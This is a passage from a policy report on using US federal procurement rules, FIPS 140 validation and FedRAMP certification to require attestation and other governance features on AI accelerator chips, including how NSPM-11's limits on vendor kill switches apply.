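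4. If it later finds or suspects a banned chip, it reports this to the contracting officer in writing within 72 hours.

The Council expects about 45,900 prime contractors and 229,500 subcontractors to make the inquiry, and estimates the total cost at about $1.86 billion over ten years. Suppliers that disclose honestly are protected from civil liability, but a firm that assembled the product itself must also show that it tried to remove the chip.

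All of this relies on paperwork. The Council considered requiring evidence such as a hardware bill of materials, a list of every component in a product, but decided against it because few electronics firms use such lists and the cost would be high. It left open adding the requirement later if industry adopts them.

A governed-accelerator rule would be easier to check in one respect but harder to write. Accelerators that can attest already produce their own evidence, and only a handful of companies make them, so the government would not have to trust a quarter of a million certifications. But Section 5949 bans products by manufacturer name, which is simple to put into a clause, while a rule requiring a feature has to define what counts as having it. For instance, it would need to specify whether a report on each GPU is enough or whether the whole server must attest as one system.

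The proposed rule also requires certain chip firms to tell their non-government customers when a product contains a banned chip. Congress used a purchasing statute to give private buyers information they had not asked for. This is some precedent for a rule that makes attestation available to them.

### What the civilian AI rules leave out

Civilian agencies have newer rules on buying AI, but these barely cover hardware. OMB memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), tells agencies to test AI systems before buying them, protect government data and avoid dependence on one supplier. Its main text sets no requirements for the chips these systems run on, though the memo commits OMB to writing "playbooks" on particular kinds of AI, with "specialized computing infrastructure" as one example.

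Parts of the memo would make a hardware requirement harder to add. It strongly encourages agencies to specify the performance they need instead of the technical means, and an attestation rule specifies a technical means. Its warnings about supplier lock-in might also count against a requirement that Nvidia currently meets more fully than its rivals. However, agencies must obtain a security authorisation before they deploy any AI system, and an official could ask for attestation reports at that point without a new regulation. The memo does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI bought for national security systems, where buyers have the strongest reason to ask for these reports.

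The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large shared contracts for other agencies, has gone further and written a clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI capabilities in general and defined "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. After industry complained, GSA published a narrower draft in June and issued the final clause on 28 September.

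By then the clause covered only language models, and only purchases in which the model is a material feature and government data enters or leaves it. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes duties on data retention, access, location, deletion and security incident reporting, but none on accelerators. Contractors must pass some of these duties down to subcontractors that handle government data. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that subcontractors can use "attestations" and existing FedRAMP or audit material to show they are fit to take on these duties. "Attestations" here has its older purchasing meaning of written statements by a company, so a purchasing officer who asks for attestation without defining it may well receive only a written statement.

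The restriction on where data may go is the part of the clause most closely related to hardware. A contractor that promises to keep government data in the United States could support that promise with timing checks on its GPUs, but the clause currently requires only the promise.

### The conflict with NSPM-11

In June 2026 President Trump signed a directive on national security agencies' use of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires the agencies to use "contractual clauses" or other means to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can, "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which military missions depend.

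The grammar doesn't make clear what that phrase qualifies. If it applies only to modification, a company may not hold a switch that disables the system, even with the government's agreement. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), supports a looser reading, in which prior approval can also permit disabling and degrading the system. But the fact sheet applies the restriction to more parties, covering every "entity, commercial or otherwise".

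The memorandum also tests for capability, so a company could fail without ever using its switch. Taken literally, this would rule out most rented computing, since any cloud firm can turn off its own servers. Agencies will presumably have to accept a contractual promise in such cases, and the words "contractual clauses" suggest that the drafters expected this. The test gives quite different results for the features proposed for governed accelerators.

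Attestation is acceptable if the agency controls what happens after the report. A signed report disables nothing by itself, but software that acts on it automatically can disable a system. For example, if an agency's system refuses to release decryption keys to any GPU whose certificate Nvidia has revoked, Nvidia could stop a mission system from starting, perhaps just through a mistake in its database. The agency can avoid this by running its own verifier, keeping its own copies of the approved values, and letting a commander override a failed check, though each of these weakens the check a little.

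**Location reports** pass too, since a missed or late reply means only that the trusted server did not get an answer in time. But they raise a concern about secrecy, because the memorandum also requires agencies to protect the confidentiality of AI systems, and the Pentagon is unlikely to want a commercial server that records where its accelerators are. The Pentagon could run the trusted servers itself.

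**An operating licence held by the vendor** fails on any ordinary reading. If the chip slows down or stops when its licence expires, whoever renews the licence can degrade the system by doing nothing. An offline licence only delays this. The vendor could comply by issuing a licence at the outset that lasts as long as the chip, but that would defeat most of the licence's purpose. Under the looser reading, the government might approve the arrangement in advance, though a military commander seems unlikely to ask for it.

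**An operating licence held by the government** is the hardest case. A federal agency is neither a commercial entity nor an adversary, so the memorandum's wording allows it. The fact sheet's wording might not, if the Commerce Department held the licences for the Pentagon's chips without the Pentagon's agreement. A more practical difficulty is that the chipmaker still writes and signs the firmware that enforces the licence. If it can replace that firmware, it can change the rule even if it never has a licence key. An adversary that stole the government's licensing key could also withhold renewals from the military or forge them for itself. A licence held by an allied government or an international body falls outside the memorandum's two categories, and its drafters may not have considered that case.

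The same reasoning applies to the proposal from Petrie and colleagues that a chip's guarantee processor could block the chip unless the owner installs regular firmware updates. A vendor that supplies the updates can stop the chip by withholding them. The Chip Security Act avoids this conflict because its sponsors disclaimed kill switches.

However, NSPM-11 gives national security agencies reasons to want reporting features. It calls for testing and verifying the integrity of AI systems, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. It also orders a roadmap for advanced computing facilities with high security requirements, and it is easier to ask for attestation in the specification for a new facility than in a government-wide regulation.

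Companies have reason to take the memorandum seriously because it directs agencies to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with firms that repeatedly act against its policies, including subcontractors. In *Harden It or Ship It?* (2026), the law firm Ward & Berry expects the assurance demands to arrive through familiar channels such as CMMC and NIST controls, with tougher representations and audit rights down the supply chain. A chipmaker that added vendor-controlled licensing to its chips to satisfy one part of the government could lose business from another. To sell to both, it would have to offer chips without the licensing or let customers switch it off.

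### How exceptions hollow out a rule

Every purchasing rule has exceptions, mostly for good reason, since an agency that cannot get a compliant product may still need to do its job. The exceptions in the semiconductor proposal add up quickly. Agencies may keep equipment bought before the ban and buy spare parts for it throughout its life. Commercial products with no alternative source get an extra year, until December 2028. After that, the head of an agency can waive the ban for up to two years if no compliant product is available when needed at a reasonable price and the waiver would not endanger critical national security interests. The Secretary of Defense and four other senior officials can each issue waivers for any agency.

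The FAR Council describes all this as "a bridge to near-term compliance", but the proposed text does not limit how many times a waiver can be renewed. The same terms in a rule on accelerators would let an agency fill a data centre with ungoverned chips the day before the rule took effect and run them until they wore out. An agency that had built its software around Google's TPUs could ask for a waiver by arguing that it could not get an attestable version in time.

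Waivers under NSPM-11 are harder to get. They have a shorter term of no more than a year, so an agency that still needs one must ask again. The head of the agency must also personally report each waiver in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, which puts a senior official's name to the request. Another defence-act provision bars Pentagon use of AI from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers but allows case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

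Courts can add exceptions that the executive branch did not want. In July 2026 a federal court in California ordered the Department of Defense to suspend, for Alibaba alone, a ban on contracting with firms that share lobbyists with listed Chinese military companies. The department had to revise its purchasing instructions to match. A chipmaker shut out by a rule on governed accelerators would have the same incentive to sue.

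The federal government's attempt to choose a networking standard shows where such exceptions can lead. In the 1980s, international standards bodies were developing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols meant to let computers from different manufacturers communicate. NIST published a federal version in 1988, the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), in the same series as FIPS 140. From August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP when they bought new networks or made major upgrades to old ones.

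The mandate had two large gaps. Agency heads could waive it where compliance would harm their mission or cost too much. Agencies that complied could also buy other networking products, and they didn't have to use the OSI ones. TCP/IP, the protocols of the internet, already worked, came bundled with many operating systems and had a growing number of users. OSI products were often late and expensive, and few applications ran on them. Many buyers therefore acquired OSI software to meet the requirement but kept using TCP/IP. In 1995 the government revised the standard to let agencies choose TCP/IP.

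The waivers were only part of the problem. TCP/IP was the better choice for most agencies, and a stricter mandate might only have made them waste more money before the government gave up. A network protocol is also worth little unless the people at the other end use it, whereas an agency can check its own GPUs even if nobody else does. Nvidia's attestable GPUs run the same software as before, so buyers of governed accelerators don't have to give up a product that works, which makes the comparison more favorable to these accelerators than it first appears.

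The second gap is more worrying, because it could easily open again. A rule that only required agencies to buy accelerators capable of attestation would be easy to satisfy, since Nvidia already sells them, and an agency could comply without ever requesting a report. To prevent this, the clause would have to require agencies to use attestation. It could, for example, bar any machine from receiving the agency's data until a verifier has checked its report, and require the contractor to keep the reports for inspection. Such a clause would cost more to follow and would attract more waiver requests, though an agency requesting a waiver would at least know about the rule.

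## Independent validation and the example of FIPS 140

Even a clause that makes agencies use attestation leaves them relying on the chipmaker's word that its design is sound. The US government had a similar problem with encryption products, so it had outside laboratories test them against a standard, FIPS 140, and published the results. The scheme is more than 30 years old, so its record shows fairly well what independent validation achieves and how slow it can be.

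### How a product gets a certificate

FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the parts of products that encrypt data and hold the keys. A module can be a software library, one area of a chip or a whole appliance. Gervis (2025), in *What Happens on September 21, 2026?*, dates the first version to 1994, FIPS 140-2 to 2001 and the current version, FIPS 140-3, to 2019. According to Encryption Consulting, FIPS 140-3 follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and its higher levels add tests against attacks that don't require opening the device. One such attack is measuring a chip's power use to work out its key.

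The standard has four security levels, and vendors usually seek level 1, the lowest, for software. According to WinMagic (2026), a maker of disk-encryption software, level 2 requires tamper evidence, such as seals that show whether somebody has opened the device, and requires users to log in under a defined role. Crypto4A (2026), which makes hardware for storing keys, says that level 3 requires strong protection against physical tampering and checks on each user's identity. Level 4 has stricter requirements than level 3.

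Nvidia's H100 has a level 2 certificate, so anyone who opens the module should leave a visible trace. In a rented data centre, the cloud firm's own staff are best placed to notice that trace, but they are also the people an agency might be worried about.

A vendor starts by hiring an accredited laboratory. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, slides from the testing firm Lightship Security, counts 23 such laboratories worldwide. The laboratory tests the module and sends NIST a report with a signed recommendation. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes what happens next. NIST collects a fee and makes a quick first check, then the module waits for a reviewer. Reviewers read the laboratory's documents and send back comments, which may lead to more testing. Once the two sides have settled every comment, NIST assigns a certificate number and adds the module to a public list. The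 government therefore checks the laboratory's work without repeating it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security runs the programme jointly with NIST, and agencies in both countries accept the certificates.

### Why agencies cannot ignore the list

The certificates have force because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats encryption without validation "as providing no protection". If an agency encrypts its files with an unvalidated module, the files count as plain text under this rule, however good the encryption is.

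FIPS 140 applies to how an agency protects its data, so it is harder to satisfy on paper than the GOSIP networking mandate. An auditor can ask which validated module encrypted the data, and owning a module that was never turned on does not meet the requirement.

Some FIPS 140-3 labels do not mean that the product itself has been validated. NIST lets a vendor call its product "FIPS 140-3 compliant" merely because the vendor believes it would pass. A vendor can also put "FIPS 140-3 Inside" on a product that contains another company's validated module, although NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter with the certificate number, and to compare the version in the certificate's public entry with the version on offer. For accelerators, software could do part of this comparison, since a GPU's attestation report already identifies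 its firmware.

The best evidence that the testing is worthwhile is rather old. According to NIST's *CMVP handout* (2011), laboratories found security flaws in 61% of the modules they tested, and vendors corrected them before validation. NIST concluded that without the programme the government would have less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented encryption. NIST was assessing its own programme, and "flaw" could cover anything from a weak random-number generator to a small departure from the standard. But vendors were paying for these tests and presumably thought their modules were ready.

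### How the queue grew and shrank

NIST numbers its FIPS 140 certificates roughly in order, so the numbers can be used to estimate how many it issues each year. WinMagic received number 209 in May 2002. By June 2011 NIST had issued 1,572 certificates covering more than 3,450 modules, since one certificate can cover several. The testing laboratory atsec's list, *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates*, dates number 4666 to 29 November 2023, and the software firm EnQuanta (2026) received number 5312 on 5 June 2026. NIST counts over 5,000 validated modules, of which a little over 1,000 are active.

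That averages about 21 certificates a month between late 2023 and mid-2026, but the pace was very uneven. Lawlor counted seven validations in August and September 2025 combined. NIST seems to have issued nearly 140 in June and July 2026, since ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* lists a Thales product validated by the end of July as certificate number 5450.

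The shortage was mostly of government reviewers. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people worked on the programme, and that a module needed only two to four months of testing but a year or more to get its certificate. The move to FIPS 140-3 made this worse. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that NIST had completed only 19 validations under the new standard by spring 2024, although it had accepted submissions since September 2020.

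NIST then offered a shortcut called interim validation. If an accredited laboratory had fully tested a module and submitted its report before 1 January 2024, NIST would check that the submission was complete and issue a certificate for two years instead of five. Vendors had until 1 October 2024 to request one, and could gain the other three years by submitting a further report in a newer format. Corsec warned that agencies might not accept these certificates when buying. Lawlor judged a year later that the measure had not shortened waits by much. It also postponed some of the work, because the two-year certificates began to expire in mid-2026, when other vendors were hurrying to replace their FIPS 140-2 certificates.

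The government shutdown of October 2025 exposed another weak point, because NIST will not review a module until the vendor has paid. Reviewers counted as essential staff and kept working, but the staff who handle payments did not. At about the same time, NIST told laboratories that it would review some simple modules more narrowly. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and to remove it by mid-2026.

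NIST seems to have come close to clearing its queue of modules waiting for a reviewer. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a page from a tracker that archives NIST's lists, shows that a security engine for Amazon's Nitro cards waited about 329 days for a reviewer. The review and the comments then took only 48 days. An Intel networking module in the same archive waited 250 days and spent 91 in review. By contrast, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows that on 30 November 2026, nine of the 13 modules waiting for a reviewer had waited less than five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had waited since 2025. About 50 modules were back with the laboratories, which had to answer comments, so part of the remaining delay is no longer due to the government.

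| Period | Measure | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to May 2024 | Average government stage, FIPS 140-2 | 388–402 days | Corsec |
| October 2023 to May 2024 | Average government stage, FIPS 140-3 | 620–728 days | Corsec |
| September 2025 | Average government stage, FIPS 140-3 | 542 days | Gervis |
| October 2025 | Typical level 1 module, whole process | 12–15 months | Lawlor |
| May 2025 to June 2026 | Amazon's Nitro module, government stage | at least 377 days | sec-certs |
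| June 2025 to May 2026 | Intel's networking module, government stage | at least 341 days | sec-certs |
| November 2026 | Modules waiting for a reviewer | mostly under 5 weeks | NIST |

On 21 September 2026 the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to NIST's historical list. Agencies may keep using a historical module in existing systems, but they should not choose it for new ones. If a certificate is revoked, agencies may no longer use the module at all. Gervis predicted in 2025 that late vendors would lose new federal business for a year or more, though his company, SafeLogic, sells encryption software to vendors in that position.

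Two months after the move, NIST's lists showed no sign of a rush. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) listed 244 modules under review in late July. That number had since fallen to 181, and another 226 modules were in laboratories. But some very large products had missed the date. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) of modules under test still included Microsoft's cryptographic modules for Windows 11 version 24H2 and Windows Server 2025, which had been there since April 2025. An agency buying servers with that software cannot yet cite a certificate for those modules, and if it applied NIST's rule strictly, it would have to treat their encryption as worthless. Agencies seem much more likely to be buying Windows anyway and recording an exception.

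### How far the requirement spread

The documented duty falls on US federal agencies. There is also good evidence of a duty on defence contractors, since CMMC's second level is based on NIST's control list SP 800-171, which calls for validated encryption of sensitive government information. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison warned that historical certificates would weaken a contractor's position in an audit once outside assessments began on 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended those assessments in July, which made the warning much less urgent, but the underlying duty remains. Cloud firms meet the requirement through FedRAMP, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all have modules on NIST's current lists.

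Gervis gives a longer list of schemes that adopted FIPS 140, including Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, and the Pentagon's list of approved network equipment. He has a commercial reason to make the list long, but a buyer can look up the rules of every scheme on it, and nearly all of them exist to serve governments.

For banks and health care, the evidence comes largely from vendors. Crypto4A mentions banking transactions among the things its kind of hardware protects. Digi International, a router maker, recommends its validated products for health care and financial services in Embedded Computing Design's *Digi DAL OS Solutions Gain FIPS 140-3 Validation* (2026). Neither announcement cites a rule requiring banks or hospitals to buy validated encryption. California's health-information department keeps a copy of NIST's programme page from 2024 on its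 website, which suggests that someone there consults it but does not establish a requirement.

NIST's lists are better evidence of private demand, because nobody compiled them to promote validation. The November lists include door locks from Schlage, a cinema media processor from Barco, postage meters from Pitney Bowes and a cryptographic library from Hyundai's software company. They also include Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker whose products US law largely bars federal agencies from buying. Hikvision can hardly be paying for validation to win federal orders, so some other customer must value the certificate, or Hikvision must expect one to. The lists don't show who that customer is or whether a rule requires them to ask for it.

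FIPS 140 has therefore reached well beyond the agencies that must follow it, at least among vendors. This supports the idea that government demand can shape a wider market. But a vendor can get its product validated without its private customers ever using the validated part.

### What validation does to products

A certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* advises firms to match each certificate to the exact software or firmware they run, because the product family name isn't enough. When a vendor fixes a security flaw, the fixed version therefore has no certificate. NIST has a route for resubmitting a module after a flaw becomes public, and Lawlor tells vendors to plan for such fixes over a certificate's five-year life. Until the update is approved, an agency chooses between a validated module with a known flaw and a repaired module that the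 rule treats as no protection.

A product can also lose its validated status without being changed, because NIST can revise its requirements. In the mid-2010s NIST withdrew approval from several older random-number generators, and vendors whose modules relied on them had to have the modules retested or lose their validated status.

For accelerators, this could become a contradiction. If a purchasing rule required both a current attestation result and validated software, and Nvidia revoked the only validated driver because of a flaw, no GPU in the government could satisfy both conditions that day. One solution is to validate only the small part of the chip that holds the key and signs the reports, and leave the driver to the manufacturer's own list. Lawlor similarly advises vendors to put as little as possible inside the tested boundary. The agency would then have independent assurance about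 who signed the report, but would still depend on Nvidia to decide which drivers are safe.

The cost is hard on small firms. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* says that FIPS 140-3 certification can easily cost $200,000 in fees, laboratory work and consultants, and take 18 to 30 months. A large company can spread the cost over millions of sales. Small vendors often take a shortcut. Gervis's company, for example, builds its already validated module into their product and offers them a certificate in their own name within two or three months. Lawlor recommends the same approach to vendors in general. It keeps small firms in the market, but a flaw in one popular module affects many products that look independent.

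The cost of validation would matter less for accelerators, since $200,000 is very little next to the cost of designing a chip. The delay could matter more, because a start-up with one product and no validated predecessor could lose its first year of government sales while Nvidia kept selling an older model that had already passed.

Many vendors keep the validated code apart from the code most people run. In Go, a programming language widely used for cloud software, developers select the frozen module for FIPS purposes with a build setting, according to a Geomys newsletter. Digi claims to be the first in its field to get validation "without specialized SKUs" (separate product models for government), which implies that its competitors sell such models. Digi's customers still have to enable the FIPS functions in the settings.

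Nobody appears to publish how many customers enable FIPS modes. Customers have little reason to enable them unless a rule requires it, since the validated code is frozen and may lack the latest fixes. Validated encryption is therefore much more widely available in the general market than it is used. In the terms used for governed accelerators, it is often fitted, less often switched on, and relied on mainly where an auditor will ask about it.

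### What a scheme for accelerators would need

#### A standard

FIPS 140-3 goes part of the way. The H100's certificate proves that a laboratory can test the cryptographic part of a GPU, and the same kind of test could cover the key that signs attestation reports. But the standard concerns encryption, and it wasn't written to define a truthful report about an AI server or to fill the gaps already noted in tamper protection for AI chips and in attestation policies. A new text would have to settle at least these points:

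- which parts a report must cover, such as one GPU, the eight in a server, or a whole rack with its switches and processors;
- how the device proves that a report is fresh, and how long the result stays valid;
- who may withdraw a certificate or an approved firmware value, and how a buyer should treat a status of "unknown";
- how long the signing key must survive an attacker who has the board on a workbench.

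Physical protection is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The products that reach level 3 are often small sealed devices that only guard keys. An accelerator board gives off a lot of heat and technicians need to replace it, so a manufacturer can't simply encase it. According to NIST's lists, Samsung, Kioxia and Micron have all submitted a security "sub-chip", a protected area within a larger storage controller. Chipmakers could instead have the security processor inside an accelerator tested in the same way. This would protect the key, but it would not stop somebody from tapping the wires between the GPU and the rest of the server.

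The history of FIPS 140 suggests that a new standard could take many years. Eighteen years passed between the second and third versions. Gervis says that NIST spent most of a decade on the third version, published it in 2019 and issued the first certificate under it in 2023. Accelerators will change several times in a period that long. NIST could move faster by adding attestation to the implementation guidance that laboratories already follow, instead of writing a fourth version of FIPS 140. Lawlor expects this guidance to act increasingly as a set of extra requirements.

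The standard's writers would also have to allow for quantum computers, which could one day break common signature methods. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that the most sensitive federal systems must move to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. A factory key fused into a chip can't be replaced with a newer kind, so if the standard accepted the older signature methods, agencies might have to stop trusting reports from some accelerators still in use. The same deadlines will also send many encryption products back to the laboratories around 2030.

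#### Laboratories

Enough firms could do the testing. Only a handful of companies make advanced accelerators, so a scheme might receive a dozen designs a year, compared with the hundreds of modules on NIST's lists. The laboratories would need new equipment and staff who understand GPU hardware, and they would invest in both if the rule were firm enough for them to count on having customers.

Independence is the bigger difficulty. The vendor already chooses and pays the laboratory, and some accredited laboratories belong to vendors themselves. According to *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2025), NIST is working on automation partly to let organisations test their own products and report directly. Self-testing may be sensible for a software library that NIST can easily retest, but it would defeat the purpose for accelerators, because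 buyers want validation so that they don't have to rely on the chipmaker's word. An accelerator scheme should exclude laboratories owned by chipmakers, at least for tamper testing.

#### A review shorter than a chip generation

Nvidia has recently released a new generation of accelerators roughly every two years. ABI Research says certification takes 18 to 30 months, so an agency that had to wait for it could buy a new accelerator six months before its successor came out at best, and six months after at worst. The H100 took longer. Nvidia announced it in 2022, and its certificate number, 5446, places the validation in June or July 2026, when Nvidia was already selling the Blackwell generation. Nvidia may have caused some of that delay by submitting the chip late.

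Successors may not be moving through validation any faster. The two NIST lists from late November show no Nvidia product, although vendors can ask for their entries to be hidden, and ten were. Apple has a similar problem with software. Its encryption modules for version 26 of its operating systems were still under review when laboratories had begun work on version 27.

The shorter queue makes the target look more achievable. If testing takes two to four months and review another two or three, as it did for the Amazon and Intel modules once a reviewer picked them up, a chip could have its certificate well within a year of submission. A manufacturer could also submit the design before launch, and reuse the same security processor in the next generation so that the laboratory has less to examine. Automation will probably not help much at first, because Celi and colleagues start with software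 modules. In *New Publication*, which announced a draft guide to the new system in 2026, NCCoE acknowledges that innovation is moving faster than vendors, laboratories and reviewers can keep up with.

FIPS 140 validation depends on NIST keeping enough reviewers, which it failed to do for several years. A scheme for accelerators could guard against the resulting delays with a separate review team funded by its own fees, or with interim certificates that take effect when the laboratory finishes and lapse if the government review finds a problem. Interim certificates would let agencies buy current chips, but agencies would then be running sensitive work on hardware that only a laboratory paid by the manufacturer had examined. Replacing a thousand GPUs after a failed review would also cost far more than replacing a software library.

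## Cloud certification as a way to reach private providers

An agency that rents accelerators depends on the cloud firm as well as the chipmaker, and the US government already examines cloud firms through FedRAMP. Firms must follow FedRAMP's rules to win agency business, so a new rule in the programme would bind private companies without a clause in every contract. The rule's effect on their private customers would depend mostly on how much of the company a certificate covers.

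### How a provider gets and keeps a certificate

In 2026 FedRAMP replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people had taken an authorisation to mean that the whole government accepted the risk of using a service. It also replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with classes. GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP Changed Its Vocabulary* (2026) matches Class B with Low, C with Moderate and D with High. Class A is an entry level for firms that have recently passed another recognised audit. According to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls*, a class shows how much evidence a provider gives agencies, not how secure its service is, and many firms with strong security choose Class A or B to keep their government prices close to their commercial ones.

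The older route to a certificate, Rev5, uses security controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. FedRAMP (2026) lists about 155 controls for Class B and about 410 for Class D. The provider records how it meets each one and hires an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises. The assessment must be less than three months old when the provider applies, although an assessor can refresh one up to nine months old by reviewing only what has changed. An agency that wants the service usually sponsors it by doing its own review, signing an "authorization to operate" and sending the letter to FedRAMP. Other agencies can reuse the evidence, but each must still accept the risk for its own systems.

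A certified provider has to keep producing evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes quarterly reports, notices of significant changes, and deadlines as short as 15 minutes for reporting some security incidents. A provider that neglects these duties loses its certificate.

FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. The provider shows that it meets a set of "key security indicators", short statements of results it must achieve. Class C requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator, and Class D at least four. FedRAMP makes the certification decision itself, so the provider does not need a sponsor. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened this route to Classes B and C on 31 August 2026 and set 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. Class D still awaits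 a pilot. Spheron, a GPU-cloud company, cites a report that puts the pilot between October 2026 and March 2027.

Attestation suits this design because software can continuously collect and check signed GPU reports. FedRAMP can also move faster than the regulators who write the FAR. It plans to update its rules every year, and on 13 October 2026 it changed which NIST controls correspond to several of its rules, recording each change in a line of the changelog. But the redesign has also made FedRAMP less prescriptive. It has removed most of the settings it used to fix within the NIST controls and now expects providers to choose their own, so a detailed hardware requirement would go against the trend.

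The Defense Department has its own impact levels for cloud services. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, and level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The department builds on a provider's FedRAMP evidence and adds further requirements. At level 5, the provider must also keep federal work physically separate from private customers' work.

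### How a control reaches the chipmaker

FedRAMP's rules bind the cloud provider, but they also affect its suppliers, because a provider rarely makes everything it uses. Encryption is one example. Under FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), providers may use modules validated under FIPS 140 in Classes A and B, should use them in Class C, and must use them in Class D. Keyfactor's *Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* points out that a provider remains responsible when a module inside someone else's product loses its validation. Providers therefore have a reason to demand validated modules, and suppliers have a reason to pay for the testing.

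FedRAMP has softened this rule in two ways. It no longer assumes that all federal data is sensitive, and it expects validated encryption only for sensitive data. It also accepts later versions of a validated module, called "update streams", if they add no new algorithms. A cloud firm can therefore fix a flaw and stay compliant while NIST reviews the fixed version. The same arrangement would suit accelerator firmware, which changes often.

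Nvidia has adapted its products to FedRAMP. *Introducing A New Security Baseline* promotes the company's government software as a way to avoid the patching and record-keeping that FedRAMP High requires. Nvidia has also published a reference design for government AI systems, based on Blackwell hardware such as the B200, which CoreWeave and Oracle support. In that design, customers "can also" add confidential computing through partner companies. This is consistent with a supplier building what certification requires and offering the rest as an extra.

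Class D currently includes some controls relevant to hardware, covering tamper detection, component authenticity and signed components. But it omits two controls in NIST's catalogue, one on device attestation (IA-3(4)) and one on verifying the boot process (SI-7(9)). In 20x, the nearest requirement is an indicator in FedRAMP's *Service Configuration* (2026) that requires providers to use cryptographic methods to validate the integrity of their machines. An assessor could decide that checks on ordinary servers satisfy this indicator. The monitoring indicator in FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk* (2026) mentions only third-party software.

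FedRAMP could therefore begin by adding the two missing controls to Class D. It would still need a text that deals with accelerators, which could copy the pattern of the encryption rule, optional in Class B, recommended in Class C and mandatory in Class D. A draft of the mandatory version might read:

1. The provider MUST obtain a fresh signed report of identity and firmware from every accelerator that handles federal customer data, at start-up and at least once a day.
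2. The provider MUST withhold federal customer data from an accelerator whose report fails, unless the agency instructs it otherwise. If the provider cannot learn a certificate's current status, it MAY rely on an answer less than 24 hours old.
3. The provider MUST let the agency send its own challenges, use its own verifier and receive the original reports.
4. The provider MUST keep the reports for three years, and MUST tell the agency if the manufacturer withdraws firmware that handled the agency's data.
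5. Until a fixed date, the provider MAY use accelerators that cannot produce a report, if it discloses them and explains what protects the data instead.

A provider that buys its chips cannot meet the first item alone, because it relies on the chipmaker for keys, certificates and approved firmware values. To meet the fourth, it also needs prompt notice when the chipmaker withdraws a firmware version. The provider would write these duties into its purchase contracts. Providers that design their own accelerators, such as Google and Amazon, would find the third item hardest, because they would have to let customers check their chips directly.

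### How much of a provider a certificate covers

How far the control would spread depends on the draft's phrase "every accelerator that handles federal customer data". FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) tells the provider to identify everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider decides what belongs in that set, which is the certified service. Schellman, an assessment firm, explains that FedRAMP does not want companies to spend money hardening services that neither handle federal data nor could affect it.

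A certificate can cover a single service. In 2024, for example, Microsoft added Azure OpenAI Service, which provides access to OpenAI's models, to its government cloud's existing High authorisation. A certificate can also cover a separate government region with its own data centres and restricted staff. The broadest certificates cover infrastructure that the provider also uses for private customers. Google comes closest to this, serving agencies from its ordinary US regions and using software to limit where their data goes and which employees can reach it.

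| Provider | Where agencies run sensitive unclassified work | Machines that a hardware rule would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS GovCloud, two separate US regions | Those in the government regions |
| Microsoft | Azure Government, separate US regions | Those in the government regions |
| Oracle | US Government Cloud, separate US regions | Those in the government regions |
| Google | Ordinary US regions with added restrictions | Some that private customers also use |

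Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google all rent accelerators to government customers. Precision Federal, a contractor, describes managed clusters for training and running models in AWS GovCloud, approved at FedRAMP High and defence level 5. Microsoft has GPU machines in Azure Government, Oracle supports Nvidia's government design, and Google offers GPUs in its ordinary US regions. The chip generations on offer change often, and a chip can be on sale in a region before the certificate covers it, so an agency should check the provider's current list of certified services.

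Suppose a provider has 100,000 accelerators, of which 3,000 are in a government region and 500 of those run one certified model service. The same control would apply to 500, 3,000 or 100,000 chips, depending on the certification boundary. The largest scope is the easiest to avoid. If the provider's scheduling software could send an agency's work to any machine in the fleet, every machine would be in scope. But the provider could change the software so that agency work goes only to 3,000 attested machines, which would take the other 97,000 out of scope. That would cost much less than replacing hardware, so a provider with older chips would probably do it.

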